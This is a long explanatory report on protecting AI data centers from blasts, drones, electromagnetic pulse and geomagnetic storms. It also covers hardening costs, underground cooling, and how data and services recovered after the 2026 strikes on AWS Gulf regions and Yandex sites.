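According to the US Department of Homeland Security's *Reference Manual to Mitigate Potential Terrorist Attacks Against Buildings* (2011), 227 kilograms of TNT produces an overpressure of 25 pounds per square inch (1.7 atmospheres) at 15 meters. By the scaling rule, 1.8 tonnes would produce the same overpressure at 30 meters. In meters and kilograms, Z is about 2.5 in both cases. Ordinary buildings are a total loss at a Z of 2.4, according to the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*. At a Z of 3.6, the overpressure falls to 0.8 atmospheres.

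A wall facing the explosion is under more pressure than this because air piles up against it. In the Department of Homeland Security's example, the pressure on a facing wall is 5.4 atmospheres instead of 1.7. At 3 meters from the same charge, it is 390 atmospheres. Standoff, the distance between the charge and the building, therefore protects an ordinary building more than any affordable thickness of wall.

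### What a reinforced wall has to do

The pressure from a blast lasts only thousandths of a second and passes before a heavy wall has moved much, so mass itself helps. This is one reason engineers favor concrete poured on site. The steel bars inside let the wall bend a long way without shattering, and the wall needs them near both faces because it springs back after the blast. In the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, much of the Murrah Federal Building collapsed because its concrete frame was too brittle.

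Weapons also throw out fragments of their metal casing at high speed, which can pierce a wall that survives the blast. Even if no fragments get through, the shock can knock pieces of the wall, called spall, off its inside face. In a data hall, spall could break coolant pipes and damage servers.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Security Engineering Facilities Planning Manual* (2008) sets out levels of protection. For mortars, rockets and similar weapons, the main ones are:

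| Level | Building afterward | Inside face of the wall | Fragments that may get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Not worth repairing | Spall, and close to a hole | 10 |
| Medium | Usable after repairs | Moderate spall, no hole | 3 |
| High | Usable immediately | Spall only beginning | ½ |

The manual focuses mainly on protecting the people inside. At the low level, deaths are unlikely, but the building is damaged beyond economical repair. That may be acceptable for an office, but a data hall has few people and billions of dollars of equipment, so an operator that wants to keep serving users should aim for the high level. Windows are impractical at that level, but a data hall doesn't need any.

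### From fences to deep rock

Each form of protection is suited to a particular class of threat:

| Protection | Designed for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fences and vehicle barriers | Intruders and vehicle bombs | No effect on anything that flies |
| Screens and netting | Small drones, shoulder-fired rockets | The blast still reaches whatever is close behind |
| Reinforced shell with a sacrificial roof | Vehicle bombs, mortars, small rockets | Outdoor equipment is not covered |
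| Shallow burial | Fragments, nearby explosions, lighter rockets and drones | Bombs made to penetrate the ground |
| Deep rock | Nearly all conventional weapons | The heaviest penetrating bombs, and anything that must reach the surface |

Vehicle barriers are by far the cheapest. In a worked example from a Department of Defense manual, a barrier that can stop a speeding truck costs $75 a foot, five times as much as a chain-link fence. Abilene's plot is over 3 square kilometers. If it were square, its perimeter would be about 23,500 feet and the barrier would cost $1.8 million. Even if prices have doubled since 2008, the barrier would cost about 0.01% as much as the campus. The manual also suggests two perimeters. Guards search trucks at the outer one and let cars continue to the inner one, because the manual assumes that a car carries no more than 100 kilograms of explosive. Abilene has plenty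 of room for both perimeters.

A screen makes a weapon explode before it reaches the building. A sacrificial roof does the same: it is a light, expendable roof 2 or 4 meters above a main roof of reinforced concrete, which is cheaper than making a single roof strong enough for a direct hit. The concrete is still necessary because long-range attack drones typically carry around 50 kilograms of explosive. Under the scaling rule, that charge at 4 meters gives a Z of 1.1, less than half the value at which an ordinary building is destroyed. Netting above a light steel roof may stop a small quadcopter, but it won't protect the hall from a long-range attack drone.

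An operator has to decide before construction whether to reinforce a data center's shell. The Department of Defense considers it impractical in most cases to strengthen an existing building against mortars and rockets, because the whole roof has to come off. The operator of a working data center would have to empty the hall first.

Outdoor equipment is easier to retrofit with protection. The Insider reports that some Russian operators began strengthening the defenses around their outdoor engineering equipment after the October 2026 attacks on Yandex. Ukraine has surrounded substation transformers with stone-filled wire baskets to protect them from fragments, and has built concrete enclosures over some of them to protect against drones. Walls between transformers prevent one hit from destroying the whole row. Chillers are harder to enclose because they need a large flow of air, so they usually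 get walls and a screen but no solid roof.

Shallow burial means covering a concrete hall with a few meters of earth, which stops fragments and adds mass. Three meters of soil weighs about 5.4 tonnes per square meter. Abilene's eight computer buildings are to cover about 320,000 square meters, so their roofs would have to carry about 1.7 million tonnes permanently. The buildings would need far more columns than an ordinary data hall, and engineers would have to fit the racks and pipes around those columns.

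Public guidance on heavier weapons is limited. The Department of Defense's criteria for direct-fire weapons cover rifles, heavy machine-gun calibers and shoulder-fired antitank rockets, and refer designers to a separate manual for anything larger. The National Research Council's *Blast Effects on Buildings and People* (2003) calls protection against every possible threat "prohibitively costly" and probably impossible. The operator therefore has to choose a threat to design for and rely on air defense and copies at other sites for the rest.

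### Iran's buried enrichment sites

The best public evidence on the limits of the protection that depth provides comes from June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plants. Analysts usually estimate that the halls at Fordow, one of these plants, are under 80 to 90 meters of rock. The US dropped twelve of its heaviest penetrating bombs there, each weighing over 13 tonnes.

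A leaked early report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attacks had set back Iran's nuclear program by months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Both estimates cover the whole program, so they are little help in judging the condition of the halls. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors had not been inside Fordow, but the agency expected very significant damage there because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration.

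A strong ground shock could break a data center's pipe joints and electrical connections, even though servers have no parts that spin as fast as a centrifuge. Designers of military bunkers protect equipment from shock by isolating it from the rock. The buildings inside Cheyenne Mountain, the US command center in Colorado, stand on more than 1,000 steel springs.

At Natanz, the early Israeli strikes destroyed the substation and backup generators on the surface. The IAEA initially saw no sign of a direct hit on the underground hall, but warned that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges there. It later found evidence of direct hits on the hall. At Isfahan, the US reportedly did not use its heaviest bombs on the tunnels because they were too deep, but the strikes damaged the entrances, so material inside could have survived but been inaccessible.

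Depth therefore limits the possible attackers to a handful of states, and perhaps to one for the deepest sites. But a deep site can still stop working. A data center with halls like those at Natanz would have shut down when the substation was destroyed, even with every GPU intact.

### Getting a gigawatt of heat out

Heat is the largest obstacle to putting a frontier campus underground. Suppose the operator tries to remove a gigawatt with air that warms by 15 °C on its way through. A cubic meter of air weighs 1.2 kilograms, and each kilogram absorbs 1,005 joules per degree, so the airflow has to be:

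1,000,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 15) = 55,000 cubic meters a second

At 10 meters a second, that would take 70 exhaust shafts, each 10 meters wide, and another 70 for fresh air. Water carries far more heat in the same space:

| | Air | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature rise | 15 °C | 10 °C |
| Flow for 1 GW | 55,000 m³ a second | 24 m³ a second |
| Openings, in each direction | 70 shafts, 10 m wide | 4 pipes, 1.6 m wide |
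| Fan or pump power | About 80 MW | About 10 MW |

The pipes are small enough to run through separate, well-protected tunnels. Depth adds little to the pumping power needed, because in a closed loop the water going down balances the water coming up. But depth raises the pressure at the bottom by about 10 atmospheres for every 100 meters, so heat exchangers in the halls have to separate this loop from the coolant in the racks.

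The pipes carry the heat to the surface, where removing it takes the same fields of coolers or cooling towers as an ordinary campus. An attack on those stops the computers within minutes. A large body of cold water is a better outlet because only an intake and an outfall are exposed, but few rivers are big enough. Drawing 24 cubic meters a second would take more than a third of the Thames's average flow in London and return that water 10 °C warmer.

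The rock can absorb only limited heat because heat moves through stone slowly. If the halls had a million square meters of bare rock 20 °C cooler than the air, the rock would be absorbing about 100 MW after one day and 18 MW after a month.

Cold water stored underground can cool a data center for a limited time. Cooling a one-gigawatt load for a full day would take 2 million tonnes. A 50 MW core for storage, networks and some servers would need about 100,000 tonnes a day, or 40 Olympic pools. With that much water, the operator could isolate the core from the surface for a day while crews repaired the coolers.

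Generating backup power underground would more than double the heat to remove. Diesel generators supplying a gigawatt at 38% efficiency would also produce 1.6 GW of heat, some of it in their exhaust. They would draw in about 1,300 cubic meters of air a second, which two of the 10-meter shafts could supply. High-voltage cables and fiber take little space, but they also have to reach the surface somewhere. Staff and replacement parts need tunnels, and smoke from a battery fire has to be vented.

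A well-designed site has several entrances, cable routes and water loops, far enough apart that one event can't hit them all. Losing one then reduces the site's output without stopping it. The operator should also keep spare transformers, pumps and coolers inside the rock, because replacements can be slow to arrive. For surface equipment at the Yandex sites, The Insider cites an estimate of up to six months.

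Burying a data center can save a lot of time and money after an attack. If an attack destroys a campus on the surface, the operator loses the chips and needs around two years to rebuild. If it destroys only the coolers and substation of an underground campus, the operator can use the chips again as soon as new equipment is connected.

### Underground data centers today

*Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) reports that most underground data centers occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters. Pionen, about 30 meters below Stockholm, began as a civil defense shelter in 1943. The internet provider Bahnhof now runs it as a data center, with engines from German submarines for backup power. In Boyers, Pennsylvania, the storage company Iron Mountain uses a former limestone mine that stays at about 12 °C all year. The mine's only entrance road is easy to guard but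 also easy to block.

Lefdal, in western Norway, is the closest to industrial scale. It occupies several levels of a former olivine mine beside a fjord, runs on hydroelectric power and releases its heat into cold seawater through heat exchangers.

| Site | Depth | Power | Cooling | Number needed for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pionen | 30 m | About 1.5 MW | Heat pumps that supply the city's heating network | 670 |
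| Boyers | 67 m | About 15 MW | Water from an underground lake | 67 |
| Lefdal | Several mine levels | About 200 MW when full | Fjord water | 5 |

None of these cooling methods would be easy to use at a gigawatt campus. Heating homes works for Pionen, but a gigawatt campus would produce roughly as much heat in a year as Stockholm's whole district heating network delivers, much of it in summer, when homes need little. Fjord water could carry away the heat, but only a few places have a suitable mine, a deep fjord and a gigawatt of spare power.

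The best-known data center that a company built underground because of the threat of attack is in Jerusalem. Oracle opened a cloud region there in 2021, nine floors down and about 50 meters below the surface. An Oracle manager said at the time that the facility could keep running after a rocket, missile or car bomb attack, but that depends on whether its power supply and surface cooling keep working. The facility serves ordinary cloud customers and is much smaller than a training campus.

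The gap between the capacity of underground data centers and the size of planned AI campuses is growing. The Modern War Institute at West Point lists plans for a 7.2 GW campus in Montana and an 11 GW campus in Texas, which would fill 55 mines the size of Lefdal.

### What it costs to build

The most widely quoted price for an underground data center comes from Larry Hall, who owns the Kansas bunker company Survival Condo. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports his estimate that a new one costs more than $2,000 per square foot, excluding energy, cooling and servers, or twice the cost of one above ground. Existing bunkers can be cheaper, and the firm has priced one of 54,000 square feet at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot.

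Hall's estimate needs an independent check. He sells bunkers, so he has an interest in making them look affordable, and most of his clients want something smaller than an average data center, let alone a campus.

The closest public worked example is from the Department of Defense, though it covers hardening above ground. For a small office-type building with 30 meters of standoff, protecting the exterior adds between 28.5% and 37.7% to the construction cost, depending on the threat. Strengthening a few rooms as well brings the total to 42%, and vehicle barriers add another 12%. The percentage should be lower for a data center, where walls and roofs are a smaller part of the cost.

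For a frontier campus, assume that the buildings, power and cooling cost $12 million per megawatt and that the whole campus, including chips, costs $30 million. Doubling the first figure adds $12 million, or 40% of the total. This is an upper limit if Hall's ratio is right, because generators and chillers don't double in price when the halls go underground. Multiplying his extra $1,000 per square foot by the ground area of Abilene's halls, about 3.5 million square feet, gives a much lower figure:

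| Assumption | Extra cost for 1 GW | Share of campus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Underground, with buildings, power and cooling all at double the price | $12 billion | 40% |
| Above-ground hardening, with 42% added to the same costs | $5 billion | 17% |
| Underground, with $1,000 per square foot added for the halls only | $3.5 billion | 12% |

The last figure is probably too low because it leaves out the cost of the longer pipes, the protected tunnels and the search for suitable rock. Nobody has built an underground data center of this size, so unexpected problems could push the cost above all three estimates.

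The extra construction time may matter more to the operator than the extra cost. Hall expects an underground facility to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. The capacity of the largest site has been doubling every ten months. If that continues, when a campus opens a year late, its largest competitor will be 2.3 times as large as the largest on the planned opening date.

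Jones also quotes the computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu, who considers copies in other regions the cheapest way to protect data. That holds for checkpoints and finished weights, but a copy doesn't replace lost computing capacity. An operator that needs some capacity to survive could put only part of the campus underground. If building underground doubled the price, a 50 MW core would add $600 million, or 2% of the cost of a gigawatt campus. Its heat would be within the range that existing underground sites are designed to handle.

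## What protects compute from electromagnetic pulse and geomagnetic storms?

A sealed metal enclosure with a filter on every cable protects computers from microwave weapons and from the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. It does little against geomagnetic storms, which disable power grids rather than servers. Protection against storms depends mostly on grid operators, but data center staff can use the warning time to save work in progress.

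### A nuclear pulse, a solar storm and a microwave weapon

A nuclear weapon that explodes above the atmosphere sends an electromagnetic pulse to the ground but causes no blast damage there. Its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules, and the electrons radiate the pulse as Earth's magnetic field bends their paths. *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, models an explosion 400 kilometers up. Its pulse reaches the horizon, 2,200 kilometers away in every direction. If the explosion were above Kansas, the pulse would cover most of the contiguous United States.

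The pulse has three phases. The durations below are from CISA, and the field strengths are from Horton (2019), *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, a presentation by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies.

| Phase | Time after the explosion | Peak strength on the ground | What picks it up | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Up to a millionth of a second | 50,000 volts per meter | Cables, which act as antennas | Computers, control systems, protective relays |
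| E2 | From then until 1 second | 100 volts per meter | Exposed lines, much as with nearby lightning | Equipment without surge protection |
| E3 | 1 second to 5 minutes | Tens of volts per kilometer | Lines many kilometers long | Transformers |

A geomagnetic storm begins when the sun throws out a cloud of charged gas, which reaches Earth 18 to 72 hours later and disturbs its magnetic field. The storm resembles E3, but is weaker and lasts for hours. It produces nothing like E1 or E2.

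Geomagnetic storms don't harm servers directly because the voltage they induce grows with the length of the conductor, and the cables in a data hall are short. For example, a field of 2 volts per kilometer adds up to 400 volts along a 200-kilometer power line. If the line, the transformers at its ends and the path through the ground have a total resistance of 4 ohms, 100 amperes flow. The same field adds up to only 0.2 volts along a 100-meter cable in a data hall.

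Microwave weapons act over a small area, so someone with a transmitter in a van or on a drone could disrupt one data center or substation. The field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so a device that produces 50,000 volts per meter at 10 meters produces only 500 at one kilometer. Placing the fence far from the building therefore helps, as it does against vehicle bombs. These weapons can use higher frequencies than a nuclear pulse, so a shield has to block a wider range of frequencies.

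### A metal box without gaps

The shield is usually welded steel on all sides, including under the floor. The incoming field drives currents in the metal, and those currents cancel most of the field inside. Engineers state the protection in decibels (dB):

field outside ÷ field inside = 10^(dB/20)

An 80 dB shield cuts field strength by a factor of 10,000, reducing an E1 field of 50,000 volts per meter to 5. A 30 dB shield cuts the same field by a factor of about 32, to about 1,600 volts per meter.

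Shielding of 30 dB is often enough to prevent damage. CISA models the effect of a 100-kiloton explosion 400 kilometers up on a 30-meter Ethernet cable in a building that provides 10 dB. Up to 37 amperes flow in the cable, and the equipment is assumed to malfunction at 5 amperes and break at 10. With 30 dB, the current would fall to 3.7 amperes. A 30-kiloton explosion 100 kilometers up affects a smaller area but induces more current, 88 amperes at 10 dB and 8.8 at 30 dB. At 8.8 amperes, the equipment would need a restart but should survive. AI clusters use optical fiber for most long data links, which doesn't pick up the pulse, but their power cables and cooling controls do.

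A single unprotected wire can carry the pulse through the best shield. Each power cable therefore needs a surge arrester, which diverts the high voltage, and a filter, which lets ordinary alternating current through but blocks higher frequencies. Alternatively, a motor outside the shield can turn a generator inside through a nonconducting shaft.

Air and fiber enter through waveguides, which are metal tubes too narrow for the pulse's wavelengths. A round tube blocks frequencies below about 17.6 gigahertz divided by its diameter in centimeters. A tube one centimeter wide therefore blocks the full range CISA recommends covering, up to 10 gigahertz, and provides 80 dB of attenuation if it is about four centimeters long. An air vent is a honeycomb of these tubes.

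Cooling water is harder to bring through the shield. A gigawatt campus would need 1.6-meter pipes, which block only waves below about 0.1 gigahertz when empty, and water lowers that limit further. The builder would have to divide the flow among many narrow metal tubes at the shield.

Doors need metal gaskets, and busy entrances need two doors so that one is always closed. Gaskets wear out, and a technician may drill a hole for a new cable, so staff should test the shield regularly by transmitting a signal on one side and measuring it on the other. The shield is harder to maintain in an AI hall, where operators replace parts daily and whole racks every few years, than in a military bunker whose equipment rarely changes.

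### Military and civilian standards

The strictest US standard is the military's MIL-STD-188-125. According to Baker's *MIL-STD-188-125-1, High-Altitude EMP Protection for Fixed Ground-Based Facilities*, its first part sets minimum requirements for protecting fixed sites with critical, time-urgent command, communications, computing and intelligence missions, and for testing that protection. The 1998 text is public, but GlobalSpec's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities Performing Critical, Time-Urgent Missions* (2021) lists the current revision's distribution as controlled.

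CISA's guidelines offer civilian operators four levels, based on how long an outage they can accept:

| Level | Acceptable outage | Main measures | Backup power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longer than hours | Lightning-rated surge protectors, spare electronics in metal containers | 1 week |
| 2 | Hours | Pulse-rated surge protectors, metal-free fiber, better UPS | 1 week, protected from the pulse |
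| 3 | Minutes | Shielded racks, rooms or buildings with at least 30 dB | 30 days, protected from the pulse |
| 4 | Seconds | Military standards and at least 80 dB | Over 30 days, plus another source such as solar |

A gigawatt campus could hardly meet Level 3 at full load. It would burn 6.3 million liters of diesel a day, so it would have to store 190 million liters, or 6,300 tanker loads, to run for 30 days.

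A training run doesn't need the strictest protection. A Department of Homeland Security report quoted in Defense One (2022) allows "less onerous protection approaches" where outages are not critical. The operator can restart the system or repair it with spare parts. This suits training, provided the checkpoint and the spare parts survive.

### What shielding costs

CISA expects Level 3 protection to cost far less than 1% of the system's price at many sites, and Level 4 to add 1–5% to the cost of a new system. For a $32 billion campus like Abilene, that would be less than $320 million for Level 3 and $320 million to $1.6 billion for Level 4. These percentages may not apply to AI data centers, because CISA first developed the guidelines for communications equipment.

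A rough estimate from the size of the buildings gives a similar cost. Abilene's eight halls are planned to cover 320,000 square meters, so shielding their floors, roofs and walls would take about 720,000 square meters of steel. At an assumed $1,000 per square meter installed, that would cost $720 million, or 2.3% of the cost of the campus. Filters, doors and pipe entries would cost extra, and the chillers and substation would still be unprotected.

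CISA's percentages apply only if the operator plans the shield from the start. In an existing hall, builders would have to put metal under the racks and rework every pipe and cable entry. If each hall had to close for three months, the lost computing alone would cost about $1.6 billion (90 days at $17.5 million). ATIS's *EMP/HEMP Resilience* (2026), a presentation from a telecommunications industry group, recommends improving existing buildings in steps, with money from the maintenance budget. Surge arresters are a good first step because an operator can add them without rebuilding the hall.

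### How a storm disables a grid

A geomagnetic storm induces a nearly constant current in power lines, but transformers are designed for alternating current. The induced current enters the grid through one transformer's ground connection and leaves through another's. It magnetizes each transformer's iron core in one direction, so the core saturates during half of each AC cycle. A saturated core can't contain the magnetic field, and the stray field heats the windings and the steel tank.

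The transformer also draws much more reactive power, which builds up magnetic fields without delivering energy. The grid has to supply this power or its voltage falls. Saturation distorts the current too, which can make protective devices disconnect the equipment that supports the voltage. The grid then loses reactive power as demand for it rises, and the voltage can collapse across a region before any transformer overheats.

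During a geomagnetic storm in March 1989, Quebec's grid lost seven pieces of equipment in 57 seconds and collapsed within 92 seconds. The collapse left more than six million people without power for nine hours.

Utilities can install blocking devices, usually capacitors, between a transformer and the ground. A capacitor stops the steady current caused by a geomagnetic storm and lets alternating current through. *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025), by the Secure the Grid Coalition, which campaigns for such protection, reports that one device activated over a dozen times at a substation during the storm of May 2024. That doesn't show that the transformer would have failed without the device. Blocking the current at one transformer can push more of it through others, so the utility has to study the whole network first.

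Changing how the grid runs costs less. *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 “Gannon” G5* (Mac Manus, 2025) describes the first time New Zealand's control room used a new procedure based on switching out selected lines. The highest current measured afterward was about 113 amperes, at a transformer in Dunedin. The modeled peak without the procedure was about 200 amperes.

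In North America, the main rule on geomagnetic storms is NERC's TPL-007-4, *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*. At least every five years, planners must study how the grid would cope with a severe benchmark storm. Owners must assess the heating of any covered transformer that would carry 75 amperes or more per phase, or 85 in a second storm scenario. If the grid would not meet the performance requirements in the study, planners have a year to write a corrective plan. Changes to procedures must be made within two years of that plan, and new hardware installed within four.

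The rule covers only transformers above 200,000 volts that belong to transmission and generation companies, so a data center campus that owns its transformers as a customer has to do its own study. The rule also forbids an uncontrolled collapse but allows grid operators to cut off customers to prevent one, so a campus can lose power even when the operator complies fully.

### The storms since 2024

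The geomagnetic storm of May 10–12, 2024, was the strongest in two decades. *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid* (Olson, 2026) reports that the grid stayed stable and served all its customers. Induced currents exceeded 90 amperes in five of NERC's six regions, and the peaks were the highest since NERC's records began in 2013. NERC's timeline lists only five equipment events, including a generator outage and two outages of voltage-support equipment.

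This is encouraging, but the storm was a fairly mild test. The 90 amperes flowed through the ground connection, which carries the current of all three phases, so each phase carried about 30 amperes. TPL-007 requires a heating assessment only at 75 amperes per phase or more.

The storm was more useful as a test of models of geomagnetically induced currents (GIC). Olson found that the measured currents agreed well with those utilities had calculated, although more areas still need checking. *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (Wilkerson, 2025) found that NERC's scaling factors for location and ground conditions give a reasonable estimate of the peak current at a site.

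Olson reports no storm-related equipment outages in 2025, even though a Midwestern monitor recorded one of the region's three highest currents that November. In January 2026, another severe geomagnetic storm coincided with the largest solar radiation storm in over 20 years. In *Sun releases the largest solar radiation storm ‘in over 20 years’*, Strickland (2026) quotes a solar physicist who expected no widespread effects on the public's technology. Radiation storms mainly endanger satellites, astronauts and flights near the poles.

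A study summarized in Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (2026) found widespread potential for grid failure on the East Coast in a much larger storm, of a size expected once in 250 years. Such a storm has about a 2% chance of occurring in any five-year period. In *What a Solar Superstorm Could Mean for the U.S*, Sobieszćzyk, Davis and Love (2026) suggest that a repeat of the record 1859 storm could, at worst, cause disruptions lasting days or weeks. CISA's guidelines quote an older study's warning that the country could lose over 70% of its electrical service and that recovery could take months in many areas.

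Unlike a nuclear attack, a geomagnetic storm gives useful warning. Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) presents a system that predicts, 30 to 60 minutes before a storm arrives, where damage is likely. That is enough time for a campus to send a 14 TB checkpoint offsite, which takes 19 minutes at 100 Gb/s. A campus with its own generation can also arrange with the grid operator to disconnect before the storm, which keeps the induced current out of its main transformers.

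### How bad would a nuclear pulse be?

Experts disagree sharply about how badly an electromagnetic pulse would disrupt the US power grid. The chairman of the EMP Commission, which Congress set up to assess the threat, warned that a year-long national blackout could kill millions of people and perhaps most Americans. According to Power Magazine, a three-year study by EPRI (2019) found that a pulse could damage much of the grid's electronics and cause a regional voltage collapse, but found no support for a national blackout lasting many months or years.

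The Commission and EPRI make different assumptions. The Commission puts the peak E3 field in the southern United States at 85 volts per kilometer, a figure it scaled up from measurements of two Soviet tests in 1962. It also considers damage to all critical infrastructure together, with shortages of power, communications and food making one another worse. EPRI used scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory and ran laboratory tests on grid equipment. Its study assumed a single explosion, according to *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security* by EEI, the utilities' trade association.

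EPRI also studied only the transmission system. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton warns that a pulse "would hit everything" and says EPRI planned to study power plants next. Restoring a grid requires working power plants, fuel supplies and telephones, so EPRI's conclusion about the length of a blackout is less well supported than its laboratory results.

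The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government and industry experts, objected more strongly. Its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) argues that policymakers who rely on EPRI's methods and conclusions will leave the grid without effective protection.

Both sides have a stake in the outcome. EPRI's members account for about 90% of US electricity, according to EPRI's *Written Testimony* to the Senate, and they would have to pay for much of the protection. CISA's guidelines don't independently support the Commission, because one of their two principal authors was the Commission's senior scientist. The other runs an engineering company that specializes in electromagnetic threats.

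The May 2024 storm provided some later evidence for the models of induced current that both E3 and storm studies need, but it can't settle what E1 would do to electronics. *Towards Developing Implementable High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse E3 Mitigation Strategies* (Overbye, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2022) proposes measures against E3 that grid operators could build into their control software.

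### A shielded campus or a shielded vault

Full shielding is most valuable if EPRI is right that the grid would return within days or weeks, because a shielded campus could then restart while others waited for new electronics. If the grid stayed down for a year, the campus would have working GPUs but no power, and probably few staff or users.

On-site generation helps only if the shield also covers the turbine controls, pumps and chillers. Even then, the campus depends on pipeline compressors and on the amplifier huts along its fiber routes. A low-orbit satellite terminal is a good backup after a fiber cut, but it may not work after a pulse or storm. CISA advises against relying on low-orbit services and suggests satellites in much higher orbits.

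Protecting only what is needed to resume elsewhere costs far less than shielding the halls. WaterISAC's *EMP Shielding Best Practices for Critical Infrastructure* describes the US government's advice to group critical equipment in shielded racks, rooms or buildings. A room three meters long, wide and high needs 54 square meters of steel. Even at ten times the price per square meter assumed for the halls, the room would cost about $540,000. It could hold the latest checkpoint, the software, the hardware that stores a key share, and a spare machine to read the drives.

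| | Whole campus | Small vault |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in a new build | $320 million to $1.6 billion at Level 4 | About $540,000 |
| Diesel for 30 days | 190 million liters | 1,900 liters for a 10-kilowatt load |
| What survives | GPUs and data | Data and keys |
| What the operator still needs | Power, cooling and network | A working cluster elsewhere |

One pulse could reach sites on both US coasts, so the usual backup in another US region may fail at the same time as the primary site. For this threat, the operator needs an encrypted copy and access to GPUs on another continent. It also needs enough key shares outside the pulse's reach to decrypt that copy.

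Outsiders can't easily tell whether a frontier campus has any of this protection. Satellite images show chillers and generators, but not steel linings or cable filters. A disclosure would be informative only if it stated what the shield encloses, how many decibels of attenuation it provides and when it was last tested.

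## How well did data and services recover after the 2026 strikes?

Customers with copies of their data outside the damaged sites generally recovered, some within days, but those whose only copies were at the sites often permanently lost their data. The sites have been slowest to recover. More than six months after drones hit its data centers in the Gulf, Amazon Web Services (AWS) still had no date for restoring full service in either of the two affected regions.

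### Fire, water and no power

In the first days of March 2026, drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. By March 3, AWS was warning of a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* quotes AWS as saying that the strikes damaged buildings, interrupted power and, in some cases, led to water damage from firefighting.

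At one UAE site, emergency crews reportedly switched off the backup generators as well as the main supply to contain a fire, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. Stored diesel is useless in that situation, and firefighting water can ruin servers that the explosion left intact.

Christian reports that the strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three availability zones at once. Bahrain at first lost only one zone, and the zone design worked roughly as intended there. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status posts, shows that by the afternoon of March 2 customers could again manage machines in Bahrain's other zones. AWS had also improved its multi-zone databases so that customers could export their data.

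Recovery in the UAE was slower. On March 10, AWS was still limiting requests to its object storage, according to *Major Service Disruption* (2026), a status page from Securiti, a company that ran services there. AWS was also still repairing DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. By then Securiti had regained access to one of its UAE databases, and it offered to help customers copy their data out of the country.

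In April AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain, and the whole region went offline.

### Why three zones were not enough

On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region or only in mec1-az2, one of the UAE zones. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Many of these services need two of their three zones to confirm a change.

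This explains why the services stopped, but not why the data is gone, since a third zone might still hold a copy. AWS has not explained what happened to the rest of the Bahrain region. Some services may use erasure coding and need pieces from two zones to rebuild a file, or the surviving zone may have the data but have lost the records needed to find it.

In the UAE, AWS has given up on recovering what customers kept solely in the mec1-az2 zone. It is still trying to recover the other two zones and the resources shared across zones, according to the copy of its update on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*. Data spread over several zones may therefore come back intact after more than half a year. The recovery point would then be close to zero, meaning almost no data was lost, but few businesses could survive such a long recovery time.

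If each zone had an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a year, a region would lose two or more of its three zones about once every 3,400 years. AWS lost two zones in each of two neighboring regions between March and April because the same war threatened all of them.

### The customers who got out

AWS says most customers in both regions have resumed work in other regions, but it has not given a figure. Some restored backups, and others copied data that was still accessible.

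Kong, whose software manages traffic between programs, had one of the quickest documented recoveries. By the evening of March 2, it had restored part of its service through another region, although its usage statistics were running hours late, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Its engineers still had to wait for some AWS services to start working again. Also on March 2, the software company Red Hat told its customers to restore from remote backups, ideally in Europe, according to its *AWS Outage* (2026).

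AWS began advising customers in Bahrain to leave the region after it lost the first zone there in March, and most did so before the region went offline in April. A few weeks is enough to move even a petabyte over a 10 Gb/s link. If attacks had taken down both zones on the same night, customers without a copy of their data elsewhere would have had no time to make one.

Customers who stayed had few options afterward. *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a status page from the database company MongoDB, stated in September that customers could not move their Bahrain databases to another region or restore them from backup. Backups are of little use in a disaster if they can only be restored through the damaged region.

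Data-residency rules may have kept some customers from leaving. Others may have assumed that AWS kept remote backups for them, but Christian points out that these are the customer's responsibility.

### Three Yandex sites in four days

Yandex's cloud began to fail at about 1:31 a.m. on October 8, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. A drone attack had started a fire at the company's data center in Sasovo. Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026) reports that later that day Yandex still did not know whether the equipment there could be repaired. Drones disabled part of Yandex's Kaluga site on October 9 and shut down its Vladimir site on October 11.

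These places are roughly 220 to 370 kilometers apart, while AWS keeps the zones of a region within about 100 kilometers of each other. Yandex's spacing was ample protection against a fire, a flood or a local power failure, but it only slowed the long-range drone attacks, which took four days instead of one night.

Yandex had lost all or part of three of its five large data centers. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, citing the news outlet The Bell, reports that a source familiar with Yandex's systems said losing one site was manageable, losing two would cause serious problems, and losing three could threaten the core services.

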